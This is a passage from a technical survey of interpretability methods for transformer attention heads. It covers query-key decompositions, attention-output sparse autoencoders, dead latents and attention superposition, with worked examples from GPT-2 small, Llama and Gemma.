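Training minimises the squared difference between the attention pattern these scores produce and the head's true pattern, plus penalties on the activity of the latents on each side and on their products. Each pair m is then a complete matching rule, with one condition on the current token and another on the earlier token. Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version on all of a layer's heads together, with learned weights for how much each rule contributes to each head.

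The simplest version did not work well. Its rules are rank-1, so each compares the two tokens along only one direction. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active rules well below the head's dimension. This limit matters because a score is already a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the query and key, so a description that needs 64 active rules for a 64-dimensional head is no simpler than the head itself.

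In almost every variant, roughly a thousand induction latents accounted for nearly all of the net effect on the scores, however many latents the dictionary had. In dictionaries trained on a single head, the other latents were mostly dead. In dictionaries trained on several heads without restricting the signs of the weights, half of the other latents raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled. Unlike in an ordinary autoencoder, adding latents did not reduce the error at a given sparsity.

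Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the restriction to rank-1 rules caused the problem, rather than a fault in the training. The induction latents they found are consistent with this. One handled surnames, another syllables in words starting with C or K, and another words for directions. "Attend to whatever followed this word last time" is a single rule, but a rank-1 latent can test only one property of the query and one of the key, so a dictionary of them has to split the rule into many special cases. They therefore turned to latents that compare several numbers from each side at once. They asked readers to treat all of this as preliminary. Kamath and colleagues later returned to pairs of residual-stream latents.

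### Contrastive covariance

The method of Lee and colleagues compares queries and keys that match on a given property with those that do not. It needs no training, but the researcher has to choose the property in advance.

1. Collect many triples of a query q, a key k⁺ that matches it on the chosen property, and a key k⁻ that does not. The two keys should agree in everything else.
2. Average the products of queries and keys in each condition, C⁺ = E[q k⁺ᵀ] and C⁻ = E[q k⁻ᵀ], and subtract: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
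3. Apply a singular value decomposition, ΔC = UΣVᵀ. The number of singular values that account for 99 per cent of the matrix's squared size is the rank of the property. The matching columns of U and V are its directions in the queries and the keys.

Suppose queries and keys each have two coordinates, colour and size, and each coordinate is +1 or −1 at random. The key k⁺ has the same colour as the query and k⁻ has the opposite colour, while both keys have the same size. The colour-colour entry is +1 in C⁺ and −1 in C⁻, and the other entries are the same in both. ΔC therefore has a single nonzero entry, 2, so colour has rank 1 and lies along the first coordinate for both queries and keys.

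A nonzero ΔC does not prove that the head uses the match, because the average difference in score between the two kinds of key equals the sum of ΔC's diagonal entries only. If the queries carried colour in the first coordinate and the keys in the second, ΔC would still have an entry of 2, but it would be off the diagonal and colour would not affect the score. An intervention is needed to rule this out.

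Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads they had trained. Each head received 16 items, each described by two hidden variables, and had to find the item whose variables matched the query's and output its label. The method recovered the correct rank for each variable as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Lee and colleagues then swapped only the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered directions. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention from the original item to the other one, while swapping the same number of random directions moved much less.

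The toy heads also showed two ways the method can mislead. When a head had enough dimensions, it further split each variable into independent coordinates, so what a researcher would call one property was several units in the model. Heads with too few dimensions represented both variables in superposition, and the method no longer recovered the variables' ranks.

#### Categories and binding in language models

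Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct. They began with heads that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank 1. Swapping two keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional space moved attention from an item in the requested category to an item in another. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also match on something that the five directions do not capture.

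Their other case was binding, the way a model keeps track of which things belong together. A prompt puts nine objects in nine lettered boxes and then asks which box holds the jam. Earlier research had found that models use at least two mechanisms for this. One uses order, so if the jam was the second object, the answer is the second box. The other, called lexical, uses the identity of the object. Lee and colleagues separated the two by choosing different contrasts. For order, they always asked about the same object but shuffled its place in the list. For identity, they paired each prompt with a copy in which another object, such as a pen, replaced the jam in both the list and the question.

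The order match usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical match usually had rank 9 or 10. Neither rank seemed to depend on the number of objects, once there were enough. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. These ranks may help explain why QK diagonalization failed with rank-1 latents, since matching an object's identity needs about ten dimensions in these heads.

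Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split each score into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder. In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the lexical part favoured another, although such errors can become invisible after the softmax. However, if the order and lexical directions overlap, the split attributes the overlap to whichever part the researcher removes first.

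### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

A researcher can also take candidate directions from the head's own weights. The singular value decomposition writes the query-key matrix as W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ, so that

score(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ).

Each term pairs one direction on the query side with one on the key side, and the number of terms is at most the head's dimension. The sum is exact and doesn't need a dictionary. It is useful for interpretation only if a few terms account for most of the score.

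In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that this was often the case in GPT-2 small. They used the standard indirect object identification test, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To separate signal from noise, they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. If the terms are 4, 2, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.4, the last three add up to −0.1 and count as noise, which leaves 4 and 2. Typically 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. They then looked for the earlier heads that had written into the remaining directions.

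#### From scores to attention

In a follow-up, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella defined the problem in causal terms. For a head that attends from one token to another, they looked for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written in those directions. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC).

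To keep the calculation linear, ACC replaces the softmax with "relative attention", the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others. It is always positive when a token gets more than an equal share of attention, but it counts every competing token equally. Suppose four tokens have scores of 5, 4, −10 and −10, which gives the first an attention weight of 0.73. Lowering either the 4 or one of the −10s by 3 raises the first token's relative attention by 1, but lowering the 4 raises its attention weight to 0.98, while lowering a −10 leaves it at 0.73. ACC can therefore credit components that made no difference to the attention pattern.

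Franco and Crovella also found "control signals", which make a head attend to an "attention sink". An attention sink is a token, such as the first in the text, that heads attend to when there is nothing useful to copy. Wynroe and Sharkey had found a similar query latent, which was active on many tokens and raised attention to the start-of-text marker.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) replaced the linear measure with the softmax itself in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their version, ACC++, works as follows for one head and one pair of tokens.

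1. Split the residual stream at each token into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, this gives about 7,500 candidates at one token.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight.
4. Remove them in that order, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

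The signals removed in the last step are the explanation. Repeating the procedure for the earlier heads that produced them builds a graph for the whole prompt from a single run of the model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues also moved position encodings and biases out of the matrix and into the token vectors, so each head has one set of singular vectors regardless of the distance between tokens.

On indirect object identification, the average graph shrank from 688 components and 7,086 links to 87 components and 215 links for Gemma 2 2B, and from 205 components and 639 links to 85 components and 154 links for GPT-2 small. Removing the selected signals lowers the attention by construction, so the drop in attention is not independent evidence that the explanation is right. Franco, Rohr and colleagues also found that deleting subsets of the signals often changed the model's performance on the task,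 although it barely altered the residual stream. The greedy search may not find the smallest possible set, and the threshold is a rule of thumb.

A language model described each signal, and the signal counted as interpretable if a separate test found that the description fitted its strongest examples better than random text. The share of interpretable signals was 63 per cent in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. This is a fairly low bar, since a vague description can pass if it does better than chance. Because the share fell as the models got larger, it is also unclear how well the method would work on much larger ones.

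The signals can show differences in computation that a list of heads would not. In GPT-2 small, the same final head finds the answer whether the recipient's name comes first or second in the opening clause, but it receives different signals in the two cases. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark the name as the second item in a parallel pair, and the final head matches on that mark. This cue can't identify the name when the recipient comes first, and the final head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. ACC++ does not explain how an MLP layer produces a signal, so the trace stops wherever an MLP is the source.

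### When singular vectors match features

The singular vectors of a matrix are always at right angles to each other, but a model's features need not be, so it is not obvious that the two should coincide. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when they do.

One toy model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its single attention head had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, W_QK had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. Both features had also become orthogonal to all the others. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to match, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

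For one pair, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella proved more precisely that the singular vector is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁, where x₁ is the query feature and Σ_X is a matrix that describes how all the query-side features are spread out. This is the feature direction corrected for its overlap with other features. It matches the feature's own direction when the features are spread evenly in all directions, which they are not in real models. When they made the toy features as unevenly spread as they estimated GPT-2's to be, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

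The larger run gave every pair a different target strength. With equal strengths, the decomposition would not be unique, because singular vectors with equal singular values can be rotated among themselves. Only the space they span would be meaningful. This could matter for matches like the lexical one in the binding heads, where about ten dimensions may contribute similarly. A head may also match on more features than it has dimensions. When this happened in the toy model, some features shared directions, although most singular vectors still lined up with a feature.

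In real models the features are unknown, so alignment could be tested only through one of its consequences. When a head attends because of a few features, a few singular directions should account for its relative attention. In Pythia-160M, one to four directions were typically enough for the heads involved in indirect object identification, and this number fell during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the effect, so a few large singular values alone do not explain it. Some of the largest contributions came from directions with small singular values. Not every head showed the effect. For those that did, the result supports alignment but does not show that any particular singular vector is a feature.

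### How the methods compare

| Method | Contrast chosen in advance? | Heads covered | Pattern or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear dictionaries | No | All heads in a layer | Pattern |
| QK diagonalization | No | One head, or all heads in a layer | Pattern, with a large error |
| Contrastive covariance | Yes | Heads selected for a known behaviour | Score |
| ACC | No | Heads that matter for one prompt | Score relative to the average |
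| ACC++ | No | Heads that matter for one prompt | One attention weight at a time |

No method in the table has fully explained every head in a model. The trained dictionaries could in principle cover every layer, but the published tests are small. ACC and ACC++ can analyse any head, but a trace includes only the heads that contributed to the chosen output. Lee and colleagues studied three category heads and nine binding heads in Llama.

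Contrastive covariance requires researchers to choose a contrast, so it can't reveal a kind of match that nobody thought to test. But that choice also gives each component a meaning. Lee and colleagues point out that an unsupervised method might find two components that both make a head attend to the same token, and a researcher looking only at the attention couldn't tell what distinguishes them.

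The difference between explaining attention scores and explaining the attention pattern is also one of degree. Unlike the pair terms of Kamath and colleagues, ACC++ accounts for competing tokens when it measures a signal's effect. But it only explains why one attention weight was high on one prompt, and doesn't give a rule for how the head would divide its attention on another.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key weight matrices into subcomponents. It distinguishes the fixed strength of the interaction between a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent from its strength on a particular text, which is high only if both are active. In one example, a query subcomponent responds strongly to forms of "to be". On some of these words it is highly active but has no causal importance, because it can affect attention only when a key subcomponent it interacts with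 is active at an earlier token.

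## Dictionaries trained on attention outputs

Query-key methods explain which tokens a head attends to. Another approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of a layer's heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained these dictionaries on every layer of GPT-2 small, one layer of Gemma 2B and one layer of a small two-layer transformer. An attention-output dictionary describes only what a single attention layer added at a token, rather than everything that has accumulated there in the residual stream.

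### How the dictionary works

Head k first mixes value vectors, vₖ(j) = W_V xⱼ, according to its attention weights:

gₖ = Σⱼ Aₖ(i, j) vₖ(j)

An output matrix, W_O, then maps the mixture into the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues train their dictionary on the activations just before this step. For each token, they concatenate the mixtures from all the heads in the layer into one vector, g = [g₁, g₂, …, g_H]. In GPT-2 small, g has 12 × 64 = 768 entries.

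They train one dictionary per layer instead of one per head because several heads may write a feature together. They use the activations before W_O because each head still has its own block of 64 entries at that point, while after W_O the heads' outputs are added together. Since W_O is linear, they expected to find the same latents before and after it.

The separate blocks make it possible to credit a latent to heads. The latent's decoder direction d splits into one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the latent:

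share of head k = ‖dₖ‖ ÷ (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖d_H‖)

If three heads have slices of length 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their shares are 75, 17 and 8 per cent. The shares depend only on the dictionary's weights, so they are the same for every prompt.

For a particular prompt, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution. The encoder vector w of a latent splits into slices in the same way. Before the nonlinearity, and leaving out bias terms, the latent's activation is

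Σₖ wₖ · gₖ = Σⱼ Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) wₖ · vₖ(j)

If the attention weights are fixed at their values on this prompt, the right-hand side is a sum over source tokens. The contribution of token j is Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) wₖ · vₖ(j), and summing over tokens instead of heads gives each head's contribution.

### Tracing a latent to its source

Kissane and colleagues traced a layer-10 latent on the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "he". The latent favours words such as "he" and "his". At the final token, its activation came from these sources:

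| Source token | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "is" | +0.52 |
| "friend" | +0.31 |
| "Dave" | +0.11 |
| Start-of-text marker | −0.27 |
| Each of the other six tokens | between −0.05 and 0 |

The largest contribution, 0.52, comes from "is" rather than from the name. Continuing the trace at "is" shows why. A value vector is a linear function of the residual stream if the normalisation is also held fixed, so a residual-stream dictionary can split the 0.52 into contributions from individual latents. One latent, which contributed 0.06, is active on tokens that follow a name. Its activation came partly from attention at layer 2, where the attention-output dictionary has a latent for tokens that follow "Dave". The model had therefore moved information about Dave first to "is" and then to the end of the sentence.

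This trace follows only a small part of the computation. The largest part of the 0.52 was the residual-stream dictionary's reconstruction error (0.13), and the traced latent accounted for about an eighth. The largest contribution to that latent came from the layer 5 MLP, where the trace had to stop because an MLP is not linear.

### What the latents represent

The GPT-2 small dictionaries averaged 3 to 21 active latents per token, depending on the layer, and recovered 76 to 99 per cent of the loss. These percentages are not comparable with those for residual-stream dictionaries, because zeroing one attention layer does much less damage than zeroing the whole residual stream. A residual-stream dictionary can therefore score higher even if it harms the model's predictions more.

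Two of the researchers rated 30 randomly chosen live latents in each layer and judged 80 per cent of them interpretable on average. The figure was 97 per cent in three of the early layers and 60 per cent in layer 8. With only 30 latents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41 to 77 per cent.

Three families of latents appeared in all the models they studied:

- Induction latents predict that a particular token will follow because it did so earlier in the text.
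- Short-range context latents are active for a limited stretch, such as a question that starts with "Which".
- Long-range context latents stay active through most of a text, for example one about pets.

One induction latent in the two-layer model is active on the second occurrence of a token that "board" followed the first time. One head accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in its activation, and when the latent was strongly active, more than 99.9 per cent of the variance came from earlier "board" tokens. A million tokens included 68 places that fitted the pattern but did not activate the latent. A manual check of all 68 found that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because a different repetition was stronger.

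An automatic search for similar latents found 586 candidates. Of these, 450 passed a test of induction behaviour, compared with 3 of 500 controls. Kissane and colleagues note that if many families need a separate latent for each word, dictionaries for larger models may have to be extremely wide. The rank-1 rules of Jermyn and colleagues had the same problem on the query-key side.

Three attention heads each accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the "Which" latent's activation, and together they mostly carried information from the word "Which". A dictionary trained on a single head would have contained only part of this latent.

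### Heads with several roles

Kissane and colleagues also used the decoder shares to survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each head, they took the ten latents with the largest share from that head and looked for a common theme. Only 14 heads had ten closely related latents, so they estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles.

The top latents for one layer-10 head suggested that it both copied digits from earlier in the text and completed web addresses. Removing the output of each layer-10 head in turn tested this without using a dictionary. Performance on both tasks fell most when that head's output was removed.

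The 90 per cent figure is less certain, because it depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten latents of one layer-5 head tracked the context of a text, but the annotator counted the head as having several roles because some of the contexts were unrelated. Kissane and colleagues expect the survey to undercount roles, since ten latents are a small sample. One possible reason for a head to have many roles is that heads share behaviours (attention superposition), but the survey can't show whether they do, because it favours latents that depend mostly on one head.

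The survey was more conclusive about two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant. The top latents of one head were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row had been repeated. On random repeated text, this head's average attention to the token that induction would copy rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the repeated passage was lengthened to two or more tokens. The other head's average was already 0.7 with a single repeated token. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens in real text with longer repetitions, the first head's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43.

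### Names before and after "and"

The best-known result from these dictionaries concerns indirect object identification, the test in which "Mary" is the right answer and "John" is the repeated name. Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, and others use this to direct attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". The information passed between heads includes a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but the study did not establish what this signal was.

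Kissane and colleagues deleted the layer-5 attention latents one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of latents were active there on at least one prompt, but only three, when deleted, lowered the model's preference for the right name by more than 0.2 logits on average. All three were active on repeated tokens, and they differed in whether the first occurrence came before or after "and". This suggested that the signal was the side of "and" on which the repeated name first appeared, rather than a position in the sentence.

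They tested this without the dictionaries. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from altered prompts and measured how much of the model's preference remained, compared with setting those outputs to zero.

| Change to the prompt that supplied the outputs | Preference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, filler text before the sentence and between the two "Johns"; order around "and" unchanged | 93% |
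| Only "and" replaced with "alongside" | 44% |
| Only "and" replaced with "plus" | 68% |
| Only "and" replaced with "including" | 29% |

The top row rules out absolute position and the distance between the names as the main signal. The "alongside" row is evidence against a general count such as "second name in the sentence", which would not depend on the conjunction. But the result for "plus" suggests the signal isn't tied to the exact word "and". A related latent in layer 3 also responds to "or".

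The dictionaries were not good enough to follow the whole mechanism. Kissane and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with its reconstruction. The preference for the right name stayed roughly the same in layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in layers 9 to 11, but the model's overall predictions changed so much that the dictionaries had probably disrupted something. The later layers contain the heads that redirect attention and copy the name. The researchers suspect that these layers use many latents for individual names, each too rare for a dictionary to learn well.

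These results are from 2024, mostly on a model with about 100 million parameters. Researchers have since trained attention dictionaries on much larger models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, whose dictionaries are available in the open collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. At that scale, many of the latents never activated.

### Low-dimensional outputs and dead latents

Dead latents, which never activate, take up memory and computation without contributing anything. Barez and colleagues list two general causes: a sparsity penalty that suppresses latents early in training, and starting directions in sparsely populated parts of the activation space, where latents receive little training signal. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the shape of attention outputs makes the second problem particularly severe.

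They measure this shape with the effective rank, which is the number of dimensions the activations use, weighted by how evenly they use them. If σₖ are the singular values of the centred activations and pₖ = σₖ ÷ Σσ is the share of each, then

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. In most of the settings tested, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering 99 per cent of the loss took the leading 39 per cent of dimensions for the attention output and 97 per cent for the residual stream. In two of six further comparisons, however, both on Qwen3 models, the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output.

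Part of the compression comes from W_O, which shrinks some directions of the concatenated head outputs much more than others. Wang and colleagues trained their dictionaries after this step, while Kissane and colleagues avoided some of the compression by training theirs before it. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues still had to restart latents that almost never fired.

A likely explanation for the dead latents starts with their random initial directions. If activations vary mainly within a subspace, much of a random direction lies outside it, where there is little to detect. In a TopK dictionary, a latent that never makes the top k has no opportunity to turn towards the data, because only the active latents learn from a token. Wang and colleagues report the following shares of dead latents for Llama 3.1 8B, in dictionaries with 32,768 latents of which 64 are active at a time:

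| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Dead latents | Residual stream: effective rank | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 75.7% | 3,664 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 54.7% | 3,611 | 8.0% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 56.7% | 3,634 | 0.1% |

Both sites have 4,096 dimensions. Rank can't be the only factor, since the three residual-stream sites have almost the same effective rank but the one at layer 15 has many more dead latents than the other two. Sparsity also matters. The share of dead latents for the layer-15 attention output falls from 80 per cent with 32 active latents to 55 per cent with 64 and 26 per cent with 128. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation but haven't established the cause.

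Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting point of training. They compute the leading singular directions of the activations, usually 768 of the 4,096, and project every latent's random starting direction onto the subspace they span. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, and training then proceeds as usual, so latents can leave the subspace. At layer 15, with 32,768 latents and 50 active at a time, they compared this method with standard initialization and with an auxiliary loss, an existing remedy that adds a training term to discourage dead latents.

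| Training method | Dead latents | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| Standard with auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 |
| Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 |

The auxiliary loss had already removed nearly all the dead latents at this size, so the new method's main advantage is slightly better reconstruction. At layer 7, the new method left 5,308 dead latents, compared with 98 for the auxiliary loss, but still reconstructed the activations better, so reviving a latent evidently does not guarantee that it will be useful.

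The paper reports that dead latents fell from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent in a dictionary with a million latents. Many latents still died at this size with the new initialisation alone, so the result also required SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a latent only when it is active. An ordinary optimiser keeps accumulating momentum for inactive latents, which can cause a disruptive jump when one fires. The initialisation also made little difference in training schedules that begin with many active latents and gradually reduce the number, because latents drifted out of the subspace early on.

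Raters who did not know which dictionary a latent came from found a clear pattern in 31 of 50 latents with the new initialisation and 30 of 50 without it. The method therefore produces more live latents of about the same quality.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence that uneven variance causes latents to die. Rescaling the activations so that every principal component had the same variance left no dead latents at the start of training in any model tested. In Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences, the number of dead latents fell steadily as the variances became more equal. However, variance was much more uneven in these activations than in attention outputs, with one or two components holding nearly all of it in extreme cases.

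### What the dictionary adds and what it leaves out

An attention-output latent shows at which layer and token information arrived, which a residual-stream latent does not, because the information may have been in the stream for many layers. Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output dictionaries to attribution graphs based on cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs. The graphs then showed the layer and position of each attention step instead of merging every path between two tokens, and a researcher could look up what the latent at each step responded to.

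Even so, Jermyn and colleagues found the addition only moderately useful, less than they had expected. The new latents often resembled latents already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. For example, if a graph already links "Sally" on an earlier token to a prediction of "Sally", an intermediate latent for "Sally comes next" adds little information.

Different heads can also activate the same latent on different prompts, because the latent activates whenever the sum of wₖ · gₖ is large enough. Each head's contribution therefore has to be calculated for each prompt. The decoder shares don't give these contributions, since they describe how the dictionary writes a latent on average.

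Another limitation is that an attention-output latent activates only at the receiving token. Direct feature attribution can find the source tokens on one prompt, but the latent has no activation at the source that a researcher could look up across many texts. For both reasons, Jermyn and colleagues generally preferred multi-token transcoders, whose latents have fixed head weights and activations at both ends. Attention-output dictionaries are easier to train because they need only one token's activations at a time rather than a whole text's.

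The attribution formula's most important omission is an explanation of the attention pattern. The formula takes each weight Aₖ(i, j) as given, so it shows what a head carried from "board" but not why the head attended to that token. It also does not reliably predict the effect of changing the source token, because a different token would also change the attention weights, which the formula holds fixed.

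In the indirect-object task, Kissane and colleagues filled part of this gap by combining attention-output and residual-stream dictionaries. They followed the layer-5 attention latents through a head that carries them to the end of the sentence, and into the query of a later head that copies the answer. For the later head's key, they used residual-stream latents for the name after "and". Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of latents explained 62 per cent of the variance in this part of the attention score, and terms involving reconstruction errors explained about 15 per cent.

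These pairs raised or lowered attention depending on the word order. When the repeated name had first appeared after "and", they lowered attention to the name in that position, as the 2022 account of the task would predict. When it had first appeared before "and", they raised attention to the name after "and", which is the correct answer. The 2022 account had described the heads that pass on this signal as only suppressing attention to the wrong name. The dependence on word order fits the later finding by Franco, Rohr and colleagues that the signals differ between the two orders.

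## Attention behaviours shared among several heads

Kissane and colleagues trained one dictionary for all the heads in a layer because several heads might write a feature together. Under a stronger hypothesis, called attention superposition, a layer has more attention behaviours than heads. Several heads together implement each behaviour, and each of those heads also contributes to other behaviours. If that is right, a single head is often the wrong unit to study, just as a single neuron is when features share neurons.

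### Toy models

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) presented the idea with a toy model of skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "A earlier, B now, so predict C". The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. They chose rules that share the earlier token, such as

0 … 1 → 4

0 … 2 → 5

One head cannot follow both rules without errors. Its OV circuit receives only the 0, whether the head attends to it from a 1 or from a 2, so the head raises the same outputs in both cases. When the data contained more of these incompatible rules than the model had heads, the model encoded each rule in at least two heads. A researcher studying one head alone would have seen a misleading fragment of each rule.

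Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) revised this interpretation and explained how a model with two heads can follow many such rules perfectly. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if the 0 had occurred. Head 1 attends to the 0 if there is one and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, head 1 attends to the current token and cancels head 0. If each head's contribution has a size of 5 logits, the effect on output 4 when the current token is 1 is as follows.

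| Earlier text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 0 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Contains no 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

Each additional rule needs only another entry in the two OV circuits, and the rules don't interfere with one another. The model can therefore implement more rules than it has heads without needing more heads. The trained models did not separate the two jobs this cleanly, and each head implemented a subset of the rules. Even so, the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

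In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic described another toy model that is closer to ordinary superposition. They defined five "attentional features", each with its own sparse attention pattern A_f and sparse OV matrix W_f. The target was the sum of their outputs, Σ_f A_f X W_f, followed by a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero). The model had to produce the same result with only two heads. It learned two mixing weights for each feature, m_f, and used them to combine both the patterns and the OV matrices. Multiplying this out, the two heads together compute

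Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) A_f X W_g

before the ReLU. The terms with f = g are the intended ones. In the others, one feature's pattern moves another feature's content, and the size of this interference depends on the dot product of their mixing weights. Five vectors in two dimensions can't all be at right angles. If they are unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and the rest −0.81. The errors are tolerable only if they seldom coincide with anything active, which fits the finding that superposition tended not to appear when the OV matrices were dense.

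The learned weights formed a geometry much like the one in earlier toy models of superposition. The researchers supplied the five features and their patterns in advance, so the experiment shows that two heads can carry five attentional features but leaves open whether language models use heads this way.

### Heads with several roles and redundant heads

Two simpler arrangements can look like attention superposition. One head may have several unrelated roles, or several heads may do the same job. The table compares them in a layer with two heads.

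| Arrangement | Head 1 | Head 2 | If head 1 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several roles | Behaviours A and B | Behaviour C | A and B disappear, C is intact |
| Redundancy | Behaviour A | Behaviour A | A weakens or survives |
| Superposition | Part of A, B and C | Part of A, B and C | All three change |

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several roles without any superposition, whereas an MLP neuron cannot. A neuron writes in a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in as many directions as it has dimensions, and later layers can read each direction separately. Kissane and colleagues' estimate that at least 90 per cent of heads in GPT-2 small have several roles is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

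Luger and colleagues' tool, HeadVis, helps researchers study what a head does across ordinary text instead of on one task. It plots a model's heads by measures such as how strongly each performs literal induction. For a chosen head, it shows the texts on which the head attends most strongly and breaks individual attention scores and outputs down into SAE latents. It also collects the head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where it writes most, and plots them along their main directions of variation. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours, but Luger and colleagues treat them only as a source of hypotheses because high-variance directions may have no effect on attention.

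Studying an attention head on a single task can give a misleading picture of what it does. Researchers studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines had found an early-layer head that attends from one line break to the previous one and computes the width of the line, with help from character-counting heads in the layer below. In ordinary text, the same head also attends between the two tokens of a year and between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours formed distinct clusters in the queries, keys and outputs, and few of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at fell outside them. They are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated roles, but have not determined whether it shares any of them with other heads.

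The queries, keys and outputs of the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions instead formed one continuous cloud, so selecting answers may be a special case of a single, broader behaviour. The head that attends to a foreign city in a list also does more than its task revealed. Some of the texts that activate it most are not about places, and others mention only places from the same region.

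### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues developed the multi-token transcoder to test whether features are spread across several heads. It takes the residual stream at every token before an attention layer and predicts the layer's output. Each latent works in three steps.

1. An encoder computes the latent's activation at every source token, as in an ordinary SAE: s(j) = σ(u · xⱼ + b).
2. The latent has one learned loading λₕ for each of the original heads. These loadings combine the heads' attention patterns into a pattern of its own, which carries the activation to the destination: t(i) = Σⱼ [Σₕ λₕ Aₕ(i, j)] s(j).
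3. A decoder adds t(i) d to the predicted output at the destination, where d is the latent's output direction.

Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 at an earlier token. One head attends to that token with a weight of 0.6 and another with 0.3, and the latent's loadings for these heads are 0.5 and 1. The latent's attention weight is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.6, and its activation at the destination is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Training minimises the sum of the prediction error, a penalty on the encoder's activations and a penalty that keeps latents from dying.

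Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer transformer. Many latents had clear attention patterns. One attended to items that break a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction latents relied mainly on the heads already known to perform induction, and several of these latents often had almost identical loadings. Because loadings can be negative, some latents attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what this is for, but suggest these latents may detect changes between tokens, much as an edge detector does in an image.

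They also trained a version in which each latent could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error. Its latents also looked worse, attending much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated or did not fit the latent's usual pattern. The multi-token transcoder combines patterns the same way as the model with five attentional features, so the comparison indirectly tests whether real layers resemble that model. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a "moderate update" in favour of attention superposition.

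### Where information moves and what moves

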